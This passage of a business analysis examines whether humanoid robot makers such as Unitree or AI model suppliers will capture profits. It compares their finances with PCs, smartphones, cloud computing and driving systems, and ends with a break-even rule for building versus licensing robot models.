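Unitree's shrinking margin may be a sign of commoditisation, though a shift towards cheaper products could also explain it. Its Chinese competitor AgiBot shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of 2026, according to two research firms cited by Yicai Global. Still, Unitree's gross margin of 50% is higher than the 44% that PitchBook estimates for Anthropic, so its robots are far from being a commodity.

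### Where Unitree is putting its money

Unitree's spending plan suggests that it doesn't expect bodies alone to remain enough. It originally planned to raise 4.202 billion yuan and spend 2.022 billion on robot models, 1.11 billion on bodies, 624 million on a factory and 445 million on new products. The model budget is more than three times Unitree's 2025 profit excluding one-off items, but the share sale raised about 6.1 billion yuan, enough to cover it.

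Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August that the company was putting more money and staff into AI models than into anything else (胡, 2026, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*). Research spending was 19% of revenue in the third quarter. Gasgoo reports that Wang expects major breakthroughs in 2027 or 2028, when Unitree's robots start to run such models.

But in September Unitree gave away its latest model, WLA-1.0, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,500 hours of real-world data. A company that planned to profit from selling models would have less reason to do this, although Unitree could be saving a better one for itself. A free model makes sense for a company that earns its money from robot bodies, because every laboratory that wants to use the model has a reason to buy a robot that runs it well. Nvidia likewise gives models away to sell its chips.

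Unitree is also building complementary assets of the kind Teece described. It plans to support more than 200 partner companies over five years, which would adapt its robots for work such as emergency response and industrial services. If models become easy to copy, competitors could find a network of firms with this expertise harder to reproduce than the model. But the partners might keep some of the profit, especially if they learn to work with AgiBot's robots too.

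### DeepSeek's small stake

DeepSeek, a model company, has invested in the robot maker Unitree, but its stake is tiny. It received 933,399 shares, or 2.31% of those on offer, according to China Economic Review's *Unitree Robotics prices Shanghai IPO as RMB 61 BN* (2026). The offering made up 10% of Unitree's shares after the IPO, so DeepSeek owns about 0.23% of the company.

The 2.31% is easy to mistake for DeepSeek's share of the whole company. 鞭牛士 incorrectly reports it as DeepSeek's share of the strategic placement, the part of the offering that Unitree reserved for selected investors.

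DeepSeek paid 140.8 million yuan for its Unitree shares and can't sell them for three years. By 28 October they were worth about 650 million yuan, but DeepSeek's portion of Unitree's nine-month profit would be less than 1 million. The stake gives DeepSeek almost no influence, since Wang controls most of the votes. If the partnership changes how the two companies divide profit, it will be through their agreement to favour each other as suppliers, and neither has published prices under that agreement.

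鞭牛士 cites Reuters' judgement that DeepSeek's strength is in language, not in systems that handle images and text together, so DeepSeek would have to develop much of what a robot needs. That gives Unitree more bargaining power than it would have with a supplier whose control model already worked well.

### Will the margin come "from the brain"?

Many people in the industry expect profit to move to the model. Dermot McGrath, founder of the Shanghai consultancy ZenGen Labs, said robot makers had concluded that "the margin won't come from the hardware but from the brain" (*China's robot makers have mastered the moves*, Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026). Hardware prices were falling, and Chinese robots could already run, dance and do backflips. Gao Yang of Spirit AI, which sells robot models, called the brain a robot's weakest link.

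Chinese robotics companies had made the same complaint in July, saying they lacked both a good "brain" and enough data (Chen, 2026, *China's robot firms' lament*).

Christensen's theory would predict this, and the fall in Unitree's gross margin is consistent with it. But the view is a forecast about models that mostly don't yet do paid work, and it depends on some companies building a model that the others can't match.

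The amount of investment in the field makes that harder. Chinese companies developing AI for robots raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14.1 billion) in 322 deals in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. That is about nine times the value of all humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of the year. Investors fund these companies because good models are scarce, but good models will stop being scarce if dozens of the companies succeed.

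Hardware makers could still gain in that case, because bodies and models are complements. Companies with spare manufacturing capacity, reliable repairs and existing customers would be best placed to meet the extra demand. Their margins would depend on how many rivals could do the same.

### What other robot makers' accounts show

UBTech, a humanoid maker listed in Hong Kong, sells fewer robots than Unitree at much higher prices. In the first half of 2026 it made 590 million yuan in revenue from 921 full-size humanoids, or about 640,000 yuan each. That is at least six times Unitree's average price for 2026. 虎嗅网 reports a gross margin of 66.8% on these robots, higher than Unitree's margin on its humanoids in 2025.

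The price probably covers more than the robot's body. 华尔街见闻's *优必选：2026年上半年亏损3.39亿元，2025年同期亏损4.4亿元* (2026) attributes the revenue to products and "solutions", which usually means software and help adapting the robot to a customer's work. UBTech's results suggest that customers will pay a lot for a large robot that is ready for a job, but they don't show how much of the price is for the model.

High margins on humanoids have not made UBTech profitable. Its overall gross margin was 44.7% and it lost 339 million yuan, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Research and selling costs took 42.7% of revenue, leaving little of the gross margin to cover other costs. The loss was 23% smaller than a year earlier because revenue doubled while research and selling costs grew more slowly.

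UBTech's customers are also slow to pay. 虎嗅网 reports that they owed it 1.68 billion yuan at the end of June, more than its revenue for the half-year, while Unitree's customers owed only 120 million. So UBTech probably has less power over its customers than its gross margin suggests.

Makers of robot arms and parts earn less. Huayan Robotics (华沿机器人) sells motors, joints and arms to humanoid makers. In the first half of 2026, its gross margin fell from 36% to 32%, its revenue barely grew and its loss tripled to 57 million yuan (*截至2026年6月30日止六个月之中期业绩公告*, 2026).

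Huayan has also developed a control system that sits between a robot and whichever AI model the customer chooses. The model selects the robot's actions, and Huayan's software turns them into safe, precise movement 2,000 times a second. If this design spreads, models will be easier to swap, and the software closest to the motors may be the hard part to replace. Nothing in Huayan's accounts yet suggests that customers are paying extra for the control system.

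Dobot, which makes robot arms and is moving into humanoids, more than doubled its revenue to 316 million yuan in the first half, but its loss rose 164% to 108 million yuan, according to Yicai Global. Its research costs rose 148% to about 100 million yuan, partly because it was hiring researchers quickly. Robot sales do not yet pay for the research that companies of this size need to make their robots more capable.

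### What model companies earn

Companies that sell only robot models publish much less about their finances. The clearest figure available is Skild AI's 2025 revenue of about $30 million. Unitree's revenue that year was about eight times as large, and its gross profit was about $150 million, five times Skild's revenue. Physical Intelligence does not appear to have published any revenue figures.

This comparison shows where the money was in 2025, when most humanoids went to people who wrote their own software. Factories and households are a different market because they need robots that already work. Skild also sells models for other kinds of robot, so its sales do not depend on humanoids.

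Model companies would need a far larger market to earn what Unitree does. A supplier that charged $3,000 per robot per year and had almost no running costs would need to license its model for 50,000 robots to match Unitree's 2025 gross profit. Companies worldwide shipped about that many humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, and many of those went to laboratories that had no need to license a model. The supplier could match that profit with fewer robots by charging more, but only if no cheaper or free model worked nearly as well.

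## What personal computers, smartphones, cloud computing and cars suggest

Few robots do paid work yet, so the financial accounts of robot makers and model companies can't show who will end up earning the profits. Personal computers, smartphones, cloud computing and cars had a similar split between a machine or basic service and the software that makes it useful. The outcomes in these older industries are clear enough to compare, although each industry differs from AI or robotics in important ways.

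### IBM's personal computer

IBM wanted to bring out a personal computer quickly, so it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. In 1981 it published technical details so that other companies could make add-ons. IBM's main contribution to the software was the BIOS, a small program that connects the operating system to the hardware. Compaq wrote a program that did the same job without copying IBM's code, and announced a compatible computer in 1982. Within a few years, dozens of companies were selling machines that ran the same software as IBM's.

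Microsoft had kept the right to license its operating system to other manufacturers, so it earned money whichever of them made the sale. Software companies wrote for the system with the most users, and the larger choice of software attracted more users. A computer maker could switch disk drive suppliers without customers noticing, but a machine without Microsoft's system couldn't run the programs those customers already owned.

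Intel had less power at first because IBM, which wanted a second source of supply, had made it share its designs with other chipmakers. Intel stopped sharing its designs when it introduced the 386 processor in 1985, and for several years it was almost the only supplier of that chip. A robot maker that insists on two suppliers for its model should check that the arrangement covers the next version.

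In 1999 Microsoft made a net profit of 39 cents on each dollar of revenue, and Intel made 25 cents. Dell, one of the most successful computer makers, made less than 7 cents, and Compaq made 1.5 cents. Microsoft's profit was nearly 14 times Compaq's, on little more than half the revenue. IBM's PC division lost $965 million between 2001 and the middle of 2004, and IBM then agreed to sell it to the Chinese company Lenovo. Narayanan and Kapur cite the sale as part of IBM's successful move from hardware into services.

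A robot maker that licenses its model risks ending up like Compaq, which licensed Microsoft's operating system and had high sales and little profit. But Microsoft's power came from thousands of programs that ran only on its operating system, and no robot model has anything similar. A warehouse operator that buys a packing robot doesn't care which model runs it. Language models are also easier to swap than operating systems.

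Robot bodies are also harder to copy than PCs. Compaq and Dell assembled parts that anyone could buy, while Unitree designs many of its own motors and joints. Dell's gross margin was about 21% in 1999, and Unitree's was still about 50% in the third quarter of 2026.

### Android and the iPhone

Google bought the start-up behind the Android operating system in 2005 and has offered Android free to phone makers since 2008. Google earns its money from advertising, so it gains when more people can search from a phone. But a phone maker that wanted Google's app store also had to install Google's search and browser, and it couldn't sell other phones that ran altered versions of Android. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over these terms in 2018.

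Android made phones from different companies much more alike, since they ran the same apps and often used the same processors. HTC built the first Android phone in 2008, and in 2017 it agreed to sell Google much of its phone design team for $1.1 billion. LG stopped making phones in 2021 after losing about $4.5 billion in six years. Xiaomi survived on thin margins, and promised in 2018 that its net profit on hardware would never exceed 5%. Samsung did better, partly because it makes its own screens and memory chips.

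Apple designs the iPhone's processor and operating system and licenses neither to other phone makers. In 2022 it sold 18% of the world's smartphones and earned 85% of the industry's operating profit, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

Nvidia's motive for giving away its GR00T model is similar to Google's for giving away Android, but Nvidia has less power to set conditions because it doesn't control an app store that robot buyers need. Figure's position also differs from Apple's. Apple sells to people who pay extra for design and for a phone that works with the apps and devices they already own, while a factory compares robots by what each job costs and would switch to another maker's robot if it did the work for less.

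### Apple rents a model

Apple is more tightly integrated than almost any other hardware company, yet in January 2026 it chose an outside supplier for its AI. Under a multi-year agreement, it will build the next generation of its own foundation models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, according to the companies' joint statement (Google, 2026). Those models will help run a more personal Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

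The companies did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), citing people with knowledge of the talks, had reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters.

If the report is right, Apple is paying very little for the model. The fee comes to less than 50 cents a year for each of the more than 2 billion Apple devices in use, and about a quarter of 1% of Apple's revenue of $416 billion in its 2025 financial year. Google, which supplies the model, has paid Apple far more to reach Apple's customers. In 2022 it paid $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to American court documents.

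Renting may not have saved Apple much money. Du estimated that the computing to train GPT-4.5 cost about $340 million, so $1 billion a year would cover several such runs. Apple struggled to get a good enough model in time. The deal followed months of delays to the new Siri, according to Axios' *Apple picks Google to make Siri smarter* (2026), and Apple said Google's technology was the most capable foundation it had found.

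Apple could bargain because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell strong models. It also kept control of how Siri handles customers' questions. AppleInsider reports that Siri's models will run on Apple's devices and private servers, and that Google won't receive Apple users' data. A robot maker that wants to keep its recordings from competitors would need similar terms. A company that sells a few hundred robots a year is much less likely to get them.

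An iPhone also works without a capable assistant, and Apple kept selling phones throughout the delays. A robot can't do its job without a control model, so the supplier of that model would have more power over the robot maker than Google has over Apple. The deal is more comparable to renting a planning model, which a robot maker can replace more easily. Apple still designs the processor and operating system, which have to fit its devices most closely.

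### Why Amazon's cloud stayed profitable

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. Storage looks the same whoever sells it, so many people expected sellers to keep undercutting each other. According to the blogger Harris, the price of Amazon's basic storage service fell by nearly 97% and that of its computing service by nearly 90%.

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has still stayed very profitable. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, was above 38% in the third quarter of 2024, according to Retail Dive. It was about 35% a year later. In the third quarter of 2026 it was about 39%, with an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, according to Amazon (2026).

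Managed services are one reason cloud customers find it hard to switch providers. A company can rent a bare machine from Amazon, install its own database, and later move that database to Microsoft's cloud without much trouble. It can also use DynamoDB, a database that Amazon runs, backs up and repairs, so the company doesn't have to employ people to do that work. But only Amazon offers DynamoDB, so a customer that leaves has to rewrite the parts of its software that store and find data.

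Data-transfer fees also make it more expensive to switch cloud providers. At Amazon's US list prices, storing 10 terabytes costs about $230 a month, and sending the same data out over the internet costs about $900. Moving it to a rival therefore costs nearly as much as four months of storage. In 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped this fee for customers who leave altogether, ahead of a European law that phases it out. Customers who keep their data with one company and process it at another still generally pay.

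Large customers also commit to spending a fixed amount in return for a discount. Suppose a company has promised Amazon $10 million a year and uses exactly that much. A rival offers to do $3 million of the work for $2 million. If the company accepts, it still owes Amazon $10 million and its total bill rises to $12 million, so it keeps the work with Amazon. At the end of September AWS had $578 billion of unfulfilled signed orders, as 华尔街见闻 reports, or about three years of revenue at its current rate.

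The margin overstates how well the business is doing, however, because accounting spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life. If Amazon buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, its reported costs rise by only $20 billion a year, although it has already spent the money. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Over the twelve months to September, the whole company spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in. If demand for AI falls short, the high margins will shrink as Amazon records those costs.

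Language-model companies would need their own version of these ties. A model that stores no data after answering a request is closer to the bare machine than to DynamoDB. There are also fewer large cloud companies than model developers. Amazon sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and others through a service called Bedrock. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years. If that happens, Amazon will be selling interchangeable models through a service that customers find hard to leave.

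For a robot maker, the nearest equivalent to DynamoDB might be the software that schedules a fleet, stores maps of the building and logs every fault. A customer could easily replace one robot, but replacing that software would disrupt the whole warehouse.

### Free software that Amazon resold

Cloud companies have also earned money from software that others developed and gave away. Elastic published the code of its search software, Elasticsearch, and earned money from support and extra features. In 2015 Amazon began selling Elasticsearch as a managed service. Elastic changed its licence in 2021 to stop this, so Amazon took the last freely licensed version, renamed it OpenSearch and kept selling the service. Redis, which makes database software, made a similar change in 2024. Within days Amazon and Google were backing a free copy called Valkey.

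A company that publishes its model's weights faces the same risk. Amazon's Bedrock already offers open-weight models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and a business that stores its data with Amazon may prefer to run them there.

But model developers have a defence that Elastic lacked. Amazon's programmers could read Elastic's code and improve it themselves. They can adapt a downloaded model too, but to get a much better one they would have to pay for pretraining again. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, companies that sell access to them would have an outdated product within months.

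### Driving models in cars

Cars are the closest comparison to robots. A carmaker builds a machine that moves through the world, and it can either buy the model that interprets the cameras and steers or train its own. It faces that choice for both basic driver assistance, which brakes in an emergency and keeps the car in its lane, and city driving assistance, which takes the car through junctions and traffic to a destination while the driver watches the road.

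Mobileye, an Israeli company, sells carmakers a chip with driving software already on it, mostly for basic assistance. It received an average of about $51 per system in the last quarter of 2025. Momenta, a Chinese company that listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2026, specialises in city driving. It charges a fee for fitting its system to each new model and then a licence fee for each car sold. Its licence revenue was 607 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 刘 (2026), in *上半年营收16亿元，亏损收窄97%！Momenta今年年底前将部署数百台Robotaxi*. Carmakers fitted its system to about 321,000 more cars in those six months, according to 凤凰网's *Momenta上市后首份半年报* (2026), so the licence fee averaged roughly 1,900 yuan ($280) a car.

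| | Mobileye | Momenta |
|---|---|---|
| Period | First quarter of 2026 | First half of 2026 |
| Revenue | $558 million | 1.60 billion yuan (about $235 million) |
| Gross margin | 49% | 75%, leaving out pay in shares |
| Research spending as a share of revenue | 58% | 73% |
| Typical fee per car | About $51 (end of 2025) | About $280, plus development fees |

Momenta's gross margin rose from 17.5% in 2023 to 71.6% in 2025. 钛媒体's *Momenta开启招股，物理AI第一股要讲清盈利故事* explains that most of the cost of a licence comes during development, so each additional car costs Momenta very little. Specialist suppliers of robot models hope to make money the same way.

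Neither Momenta nor Mobileye earns much after paying for research. Momenta spent 1.16 billion yuan on research in the half-year, nearly all of its 1.21 billion yuan in gross profit, and made a small loss even before counting pay in shares. Mobileye spent $323 million on research in the first quarter of 2026, more than its gross profit of $275 million. In the same quarter it wrote off $3.8 billion of goodwill, the part of a company's purchase price that accountants can't assign to particular assets. Companies write off goodwill when they expect lower future profits than they once did. In the third quarter Mobileye's revenue fell 2% from a year earlier and it was still losing money, although less than before, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026).

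Carmakers tend to stay with a supplier. Mobileye won repeat orders for basic driver assistance from all ten of its largest customers. It is weaker in China, where local suppliers compete hard. It sold a little over 3 million units there in 2025 and expected to sell about 500,000 fewer in 2026, according to MarketBeat.

Momenta's fee may come under similar pressure as city driving spreads to cheaper cars. If it fell to the $51 that Mobileye gets, Momenta's licence revenue on the same number of cars would drop from 607 million yuan to about 110 million. Momenta would lose about 40% of its gross profit, but training its next model would cost just as much.

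### Tesla and the Chinese carmakers

Tesla bought its driver assistance from Mobileye until 2016, when the two companies separated after a fatal crash. Mobileye said it had ended the relationship over safety. Tesla said that Mobileye had learned of its plans for its own vision software and had tried to make it drop them and pay more. If Tesla's account is right, this was the kind of hold-up that worries robot makers. Leaving also set Tesla back, because its next cars lacked some features of the older ones, including automatic emergency braking, and Tesla took months to restore them.

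In January 2026 Tesla reported about 1.1 million active customers for its Full Self-Driving system, which cost subscribers $99 a month and still required a driver to watch the road. A subscriber pays over $1,100 a year, while Mobileye gets a single payment of about $51 for a much simpler product. Owning the model lets Tesla charge drivers directly. But if all 1.1 million customers had subscribed (most had paid a lump sum instead), they would have paid about $1.3 billion a year, or 1.4% of Tesla's 2025 revenue. Tesla's widely admired driving model also did not prevent a decline in its main business, as car deliveries fell by about 9% in 2025.

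BYD, Nio, Li Auto and Xiaomi develop their own systems for city driving, but more Chinese carmakers use an outside supplier, according to China Services Info. Gasgoo reports that BYD fitted its in-house system, God's Eye, to about 2 million cars in 2025. At that volume, the research cost per car is low. But BYD includes God's Eye at no extra charge, according to Recode China AI's *Meet Tesla FSD's Fiercest Competitors in China* (2025). Carmakers that charge for a similar system have to compete with a free one, and much of the value goes to car buyers.

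Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and Momenta together had 72.8% of the market for city driving systems in April 2026, counting the systems that carmakers build for themselves, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Hong Kong IPO*. In Bertrand's theory, two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost, yet Momenta's gross margin is 75%. The theory assumes that buyers can switch at once, but a carmaker needs a long period of engineering and testing to put a new system into a car.

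In 2021 the chairman of SAIC, a large state-owned carmaker, objected that a complete system from Huawei would make Huawei the soul of the car and leave SAIC as the body. SAIC is now the largest institutional shareholder in Momenta and sells a car brand, Shangjie, that it developed with Huawei. Caixin's *Why China's Carmakers Fear Falling Behind Without Huawei* (2026) reports more broadly that carmakers that once saw Huawei as a future rival now worry that they can't compete without it. Huawei planned to spend 18 billion yuan on smart-driving research in 2026, more than China's other large suppliers combined.

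Seres, a small carmaker, launched its Aito brand with Huawei in 2021, more than doubled its revenue the next year and was profitable by 2024. Avatr, a brand of the carmaker Changan, has also worked closely with Huawei but has struggled to sell cars. A good AI model from outside can rescue a weak manufacturer, but it doesn't guarantee sales, because other manufacturers can buy it too.

### Volkswagen's software

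In 2020 Volkswagen set up a company, now named Cariad, to write more of the software for all its brands in-house. Late software delayed important electric models from Porsche and Audi, and the delays contributed to the removal of the group's chief executive in 2022. Cariad lost about €7 billion between 2022 and 2024.

Since then Volkswagen has bought from several companies at once. It has agreed to put up to $5.8 billion into a venture with the American carmaker Rivian and a related investment, and it owns a stake in the Chinese carmaker XPeng. Mobileye is expanding its more advanced systems across the group's brands. More than 100 Volkswagen robotaxis were in road tests by April 2026, according to DoNews. In China, a car from Volkswagen's joint venture with SAIC is the first to use Momenta's newest driving model. Using rival suppliers takes more engineering, but Volkswagen is less exposed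 if one of them raises its prices.

Cariad's losses are weak evidence that a machine maker can't train a good model. Besides driving software, Cariad was responsible for the operating system, screens and internet updates for brands that each had their own electronics and managers. Figure has one current robot and no older products to support. The losses are better evidence of how costly it is to build a large software team. Even Volkswagen, which sells about 9 million vehicles a year, found it hard to hire and organise the software engineers it needed.

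### How far cars resemble robots

Every car steers, speeds up and slows down, so a driving model needs only a few outputs in any car. Robot bodies vary far more, so one model should be harder to fit to many robots than to many cars. That would give a robot maker more reason than a carmaker to own its model.

Data is also much cheaper for carmakers than for robot makers. Every driver of a suitably equipped car demonstrates the task for free, and Momenta has recorded more than 13 billion kilometres of real driving. Robot makers have to pay for demonstrations, at least until robots do useful work in large numbers.

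The biggest difference between cars and robots may be that a car is worth buying without a driving model. A carmaker with a poor driving model can still sell to people who like to drive, and it can refuse a supplier's terms and keep making cars. A robot maker has neither option unless its customers bring their own software, as Unitree's university customers do. Mobileye, which has always sold models for other companies' machines, seems to expect the two industries to converge. In January 2026 it agreed to buy Mentee, a humanoid maker, for $900 million.

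### Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines

Narayanan and Kapur looked for precedents among industries that needed enormous investment before they could sell anything, and found that the companies that built railways, power grids, telephone networks and airlines usually ended up with thin margins, and that many failed. In the late 1990s the capacity of fibre-optic networks grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared, while the internet companies that used the cheap fibre prospered. Airlines have margins of 2% to 4%, and their investors could often have earned more elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapur found two partial exceptions in cloud companies, which made their services hard to leave, and the chip manufacturer TSMC, which came close to a monopoly in the most advanced chips. Kshirsagar's objection about regulation doesn't apply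 to the fibre crash, which was caused by too much capacity.

### What separates the cases

Some obvious explanations don't fit all of these cases. Intel made chips and kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, while Google gave its phone software away, so software doesn't always beat hardware. Amazon's cloud business shows that falling prices don't ruin every seller. Making everything in-house worked for Apple but went badly for Volkswagen.

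The explanation that best fits these cases is that a product becomes a commodity when customers can replace it without losing or rebuilding something else. PC owners who gave up Windows would have lost the programs they had bought, and a company that leaves Amazon has to rewrite software. Customers could replace a Compaq with a Dell, or an HTC phone with another Android phone, without such losses. Teece's and Christensen's theories also support this explanation.

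Driving models fall in between, and so do their suppliers' results. A carmaker can't easily change the system in a car it already sells, which helps to explain suppliers' high gross margins. But it can choose again with each new car it designs, so suppliers have to keep spending on research to win the next contract. Robot models could follow the same pattern, but if engineers can fit a new model to an existing robot in a few hours, models will be about as easy to replace as disk drives.

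These cases can't settle what will happen to AI or robotics. Business writers return to them because the outcomes were dramatic, and they may not be typical of industries where profit stayed divided. It is also easy to find a rule that fits a few cases when the results are already known. A yes-or-no condition unrelated to profit would still have a one in sixteen chance of matching all four cases, and someone who tried ten unrelated conditions of that kind would have nearly an even chance of finding at least one that did.

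For decades IBM had kept most of the profit from mainframe computers by making both the machines and most of their software. An IBM manager reasoning from that precedent in 1981 would have expected the company that built the personal computer to keep the profit.

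## When building a model pays

A robot maker has to choose between building a model and buying one before anyone knows how the market will turn out. It can still work out when building would pay, because most of the arguments about owning a model depend on a few amounts the company can estimate.

### The break-even rule

A maker should build its own model if:

F/N + c < p + h + q

F is the fixed cost of one generation of the model, and N is the number of robots that will use it, so F/N is the fixed cost per robot. The running cost per robot, c, covers updates, support and any outside computing. On the other side, p is the licence fee a supplier would charge per robot, and h is the expected cost of depending on that supplier. The extra money the maker earns per robot because its own model is better than the one it could buy is q.

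q has a plus sign because a maker that buys a worse model gives that money up. If the supplier's model is the better one, q is negative and counts against building.

h is the hardest amount to estimate, since it depends on how a supplier will behave years from now. Suppose that moving to another model would cost 40,000 yuan per robot, so the supplier could raise its total charges by nearly that much. If the maker sees a one in ten chance of this happening, h is about 4,000 yuan. Both inputs are illustrative.

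When a robot maker compares the cost of building a model with the cost of licensing one, it should leave out anything it would pay for either way, such as adjusting the model to its robot's sensors and testing the robot for safety.

### Unitree's model budget

Unitree plans to spend 2.022 billion yuan on robot models over three years, which gives a real figure for F, although the money will probably pay for several generations of models. About 36% will go to staff, 44% to research costs such as rented computing, and 20% to equipment. The plan comes to 674 million yuan a year for models alone, far more than Unitree has spent on research before. TMTPost's *With Meager Spending in R&D, Unitree Robotics Deserves 4.2 Billion Yuan* puts the company's entire research spending at 90.2 million yuan for the first nine months of 2025, or about 120 million for a full year.

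The table below divides the budget across three fleet sizes and compares the cost per robot with the average 2025 price of a Unitree humanoid, roughly 158,000 yuan. The fleet sizes are illustrative, as are the last two columns, which assume a licence fee of 18,000 yuan, a dependence cost of 4,000, a running cost of 2,000 and no difference in quality.

| Robots using the model | Model budget per robot | Share of average 2025 price | Cost per robot of building (illustrative) | Cost per robot of buying (illustrative) |
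|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 101,000 yuan | 64% | 103,000 yuan | 22,000 yuan |
| 100,000 | 20,000 yuan | 13% | 22,000 yuan | 22,000 yuan |
| 500,000 | 4,000 yuan | 3% | 6,000 yuan | 22,000 yuan |

Spread over 20,000 robots, the model would cost more per robot than Unitree's gross profit per humanoid in 2025. Building the model breaks even at about 101,000 robots. In March 2026 Unitree aimed to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids that year, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). It then delivered 18,000 in seven months. At that pace it would ship about 93,000 over the three years of the budget, so on these assumptions the plan would nearly pay for itself.

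A difference in quality would change the break-even point a lot. If Unitree's own model earned it 10,000 yuan more per robot than a licensed one, it would need about 67,000 robots to break even. If the licensed model earned it 10,000 yuan more instead, it would need about 202,000. If c is larger than p + h + q, building a model doesn't pay at any fleet size.

But N should count only the robots whose owners use the model, and many of Unitree's research and education customers write their own software. Customers outside research and education provided 26.4% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. If only that share of the 93,000 robots ran Unitree's model, each would have to cover about 83,000 yuan of its cost. This assumes that the share of revenue equals the share of robots. N also shrinks if the model works on only one robot design. Unitree had built about 11,000 robots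 of a single humanoid design by June 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *宇树科技IPO过会 英伟达黄仁勋宣布联手打造人形机器人* (2026).

Trade policy could also reduce the fleet. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO* (2026), new American restrictions could keep Unitree's future robots out of the United States, which provided 13.3% of its revenue in 2025. If Unitree's robot sales fell by the same share, the model would cost about 15% more per robot sold.

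The 2025 average price also overstates how much model cost a robot's price can cover today. Unitree's G1 now starts at 85,000 yuan and its R1 Air at 29,900 (郑, 2026, *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). A model cost of 20,000 yuan would be two-thirds of the R1 Air's price, so Unitree would have to recover most of the money from its larger robots.

### How long a lead has to last

An in-house model saves a company money only until the company can cheaply download or license one as good. Robots the company makes after that don't add to N in the rule, even if they run its own model, because an equally good one would have cost almost nothing.

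Suppose Unitree sells 40,000 robots a year with its own model and saves 20,000 yuan on each by not licensing one (the 22,000 in the table less the running cost). If rivals take 30 months to match the model, Unitree sells 100,000 robots in that time and saves 2 billion yuan, almost exactly what it spent on the model. If an open model matches it after six months, Unitree has sold only 20,000 robots and saved 400 million yuan, a fifth of its spending, even though its model works as well as before.

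Splitting the budget between several generations doesn't remove the problem. Four generations in three years would each cost about 506 million yuan and last nine months. Unitree would sell 30,000 robots in nine months and save at most 600 million yuan, so each generation would have to stay ahead of open models for more than seven months to recover its cost. If open models caught up after three months, each generation would recover only 200 million yuan.

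Leads of that length look unlikely on current evidence. According to Jin, Unitree released robot models in September 2025, January 2026 and September 2026, so it replaced its own models after four months and then eight. Open language models trail closed ones by only months, and most of the top-rated robot control systems in November were less than three months old.

A robot maker could stretch the period if it has data that outsiders can't easily collect, such as readings from its own touch sensors. It could also do so by putting a new model on robots it has already sold. If the owners of those robots pay a monthly fee, N includes the whole fleet in use, so a maker with a large old fleet can recover the new model's cost much faster.

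### Adapting an open model and keeping the data

A maker with a small fleet can avoid the licence fee and most of the fixed cost by downloading an open-weight model, training it further on its own recordings and keeping those recordings. Figure did this for the general half of its first Helix. Figure's 500 hours of recordings would have cost about $50,000 at the illustrative wage of $50 an hour for each of two operators. It also pretrained the vision part of the fast half entirely in simulation, which needs no operators.

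Unitree does something similar despite its much larger budget. It built the reasoning model in WLA-1.0 by training Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL-4B on more than 5 million examples of reasoning about physical scenes, according to 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its January model started from an older Qwen model, so Unitree replaced the general part of its system within eight months, and Alibaba paid for the pretraining both times.

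The results were good for such a small model. The reasoning model scored 82.0 on Where2Place, a test of finding the right spot for an object, compared with 69.0 for GPT-6 Astra. It beat all the open models in Unitree's comparison on seven of 16 benchmarks, but at least one of them matched or beat it on the other nine. The benchmarks test whether a model understands a scene, not whether a robot can then do the job.

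Suppose that adapting an open model costs 150 million yuan over the same three years and that the adapted model works as well as a licensed one. Both assumptions are illustrative. With 20,000 robots and the same running cost, adapting costs 9,500 yuan per robot, compared with 22,000 for licensing and 103,000 for building. With 500,000 robots, adapting costs 2,300 yuan per robot, still less than the 6,000 for building.

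For a company that can adapt a model this cheaply, the licence fee no longer matters much to the decision. Building from scratch pays only if the resulting robot is worth more than one with an adapted model. To recover the extra 1.87 billion yuan, the company would need to earn about 3,700 yuan more per robot if it sold 500,000 robots. If it sold 20,000, it would need about 94,000 yuan more per robot, which is more than Unitree charges for a basic G1.

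Competitors can download the same starting model, so a robot maker's adapted version differs from theirs mainly because of its recordings and the skill of its engineers. The maker can also reuse the recordings when a better open model comes out. But a competitor could soon match $50,000 worth of demonstrations. Recordings of rare failures at customers' sites would be harder to copy, because a maker can collect them only by putting robots to work there.

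Unitree says it will release its data sets along with the model and the code, which would give up even this advantage. Figure sells the model and the body together, so it has more reason to keep its recordings private.

A robotics company that adapts an existing model can start only from what others choose to release. If the best open model can't use fingertip sensors or control a whole body, the company has to build that part itself or wait for someone else to release it.

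### If both general and control models become cheap

The value of each strategy depends on whether general models, control models or both become commodities. Suppose competition pushes the licence fee for a control model down to 2,000 yuan per robot and the cost of dependence down to 1,000. A maker that built its own model would avoid both but spend 2,000 yuan per robot running it, for a saving of 1,000. Unitree would have to sell 2 million robots to recover its budget.

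An integrated maker such as Figure would then have to earn its profit from its hardware, factories and service, and would lose most of what it had spent on models. Its engineers could still fit other companies' models to its robots.

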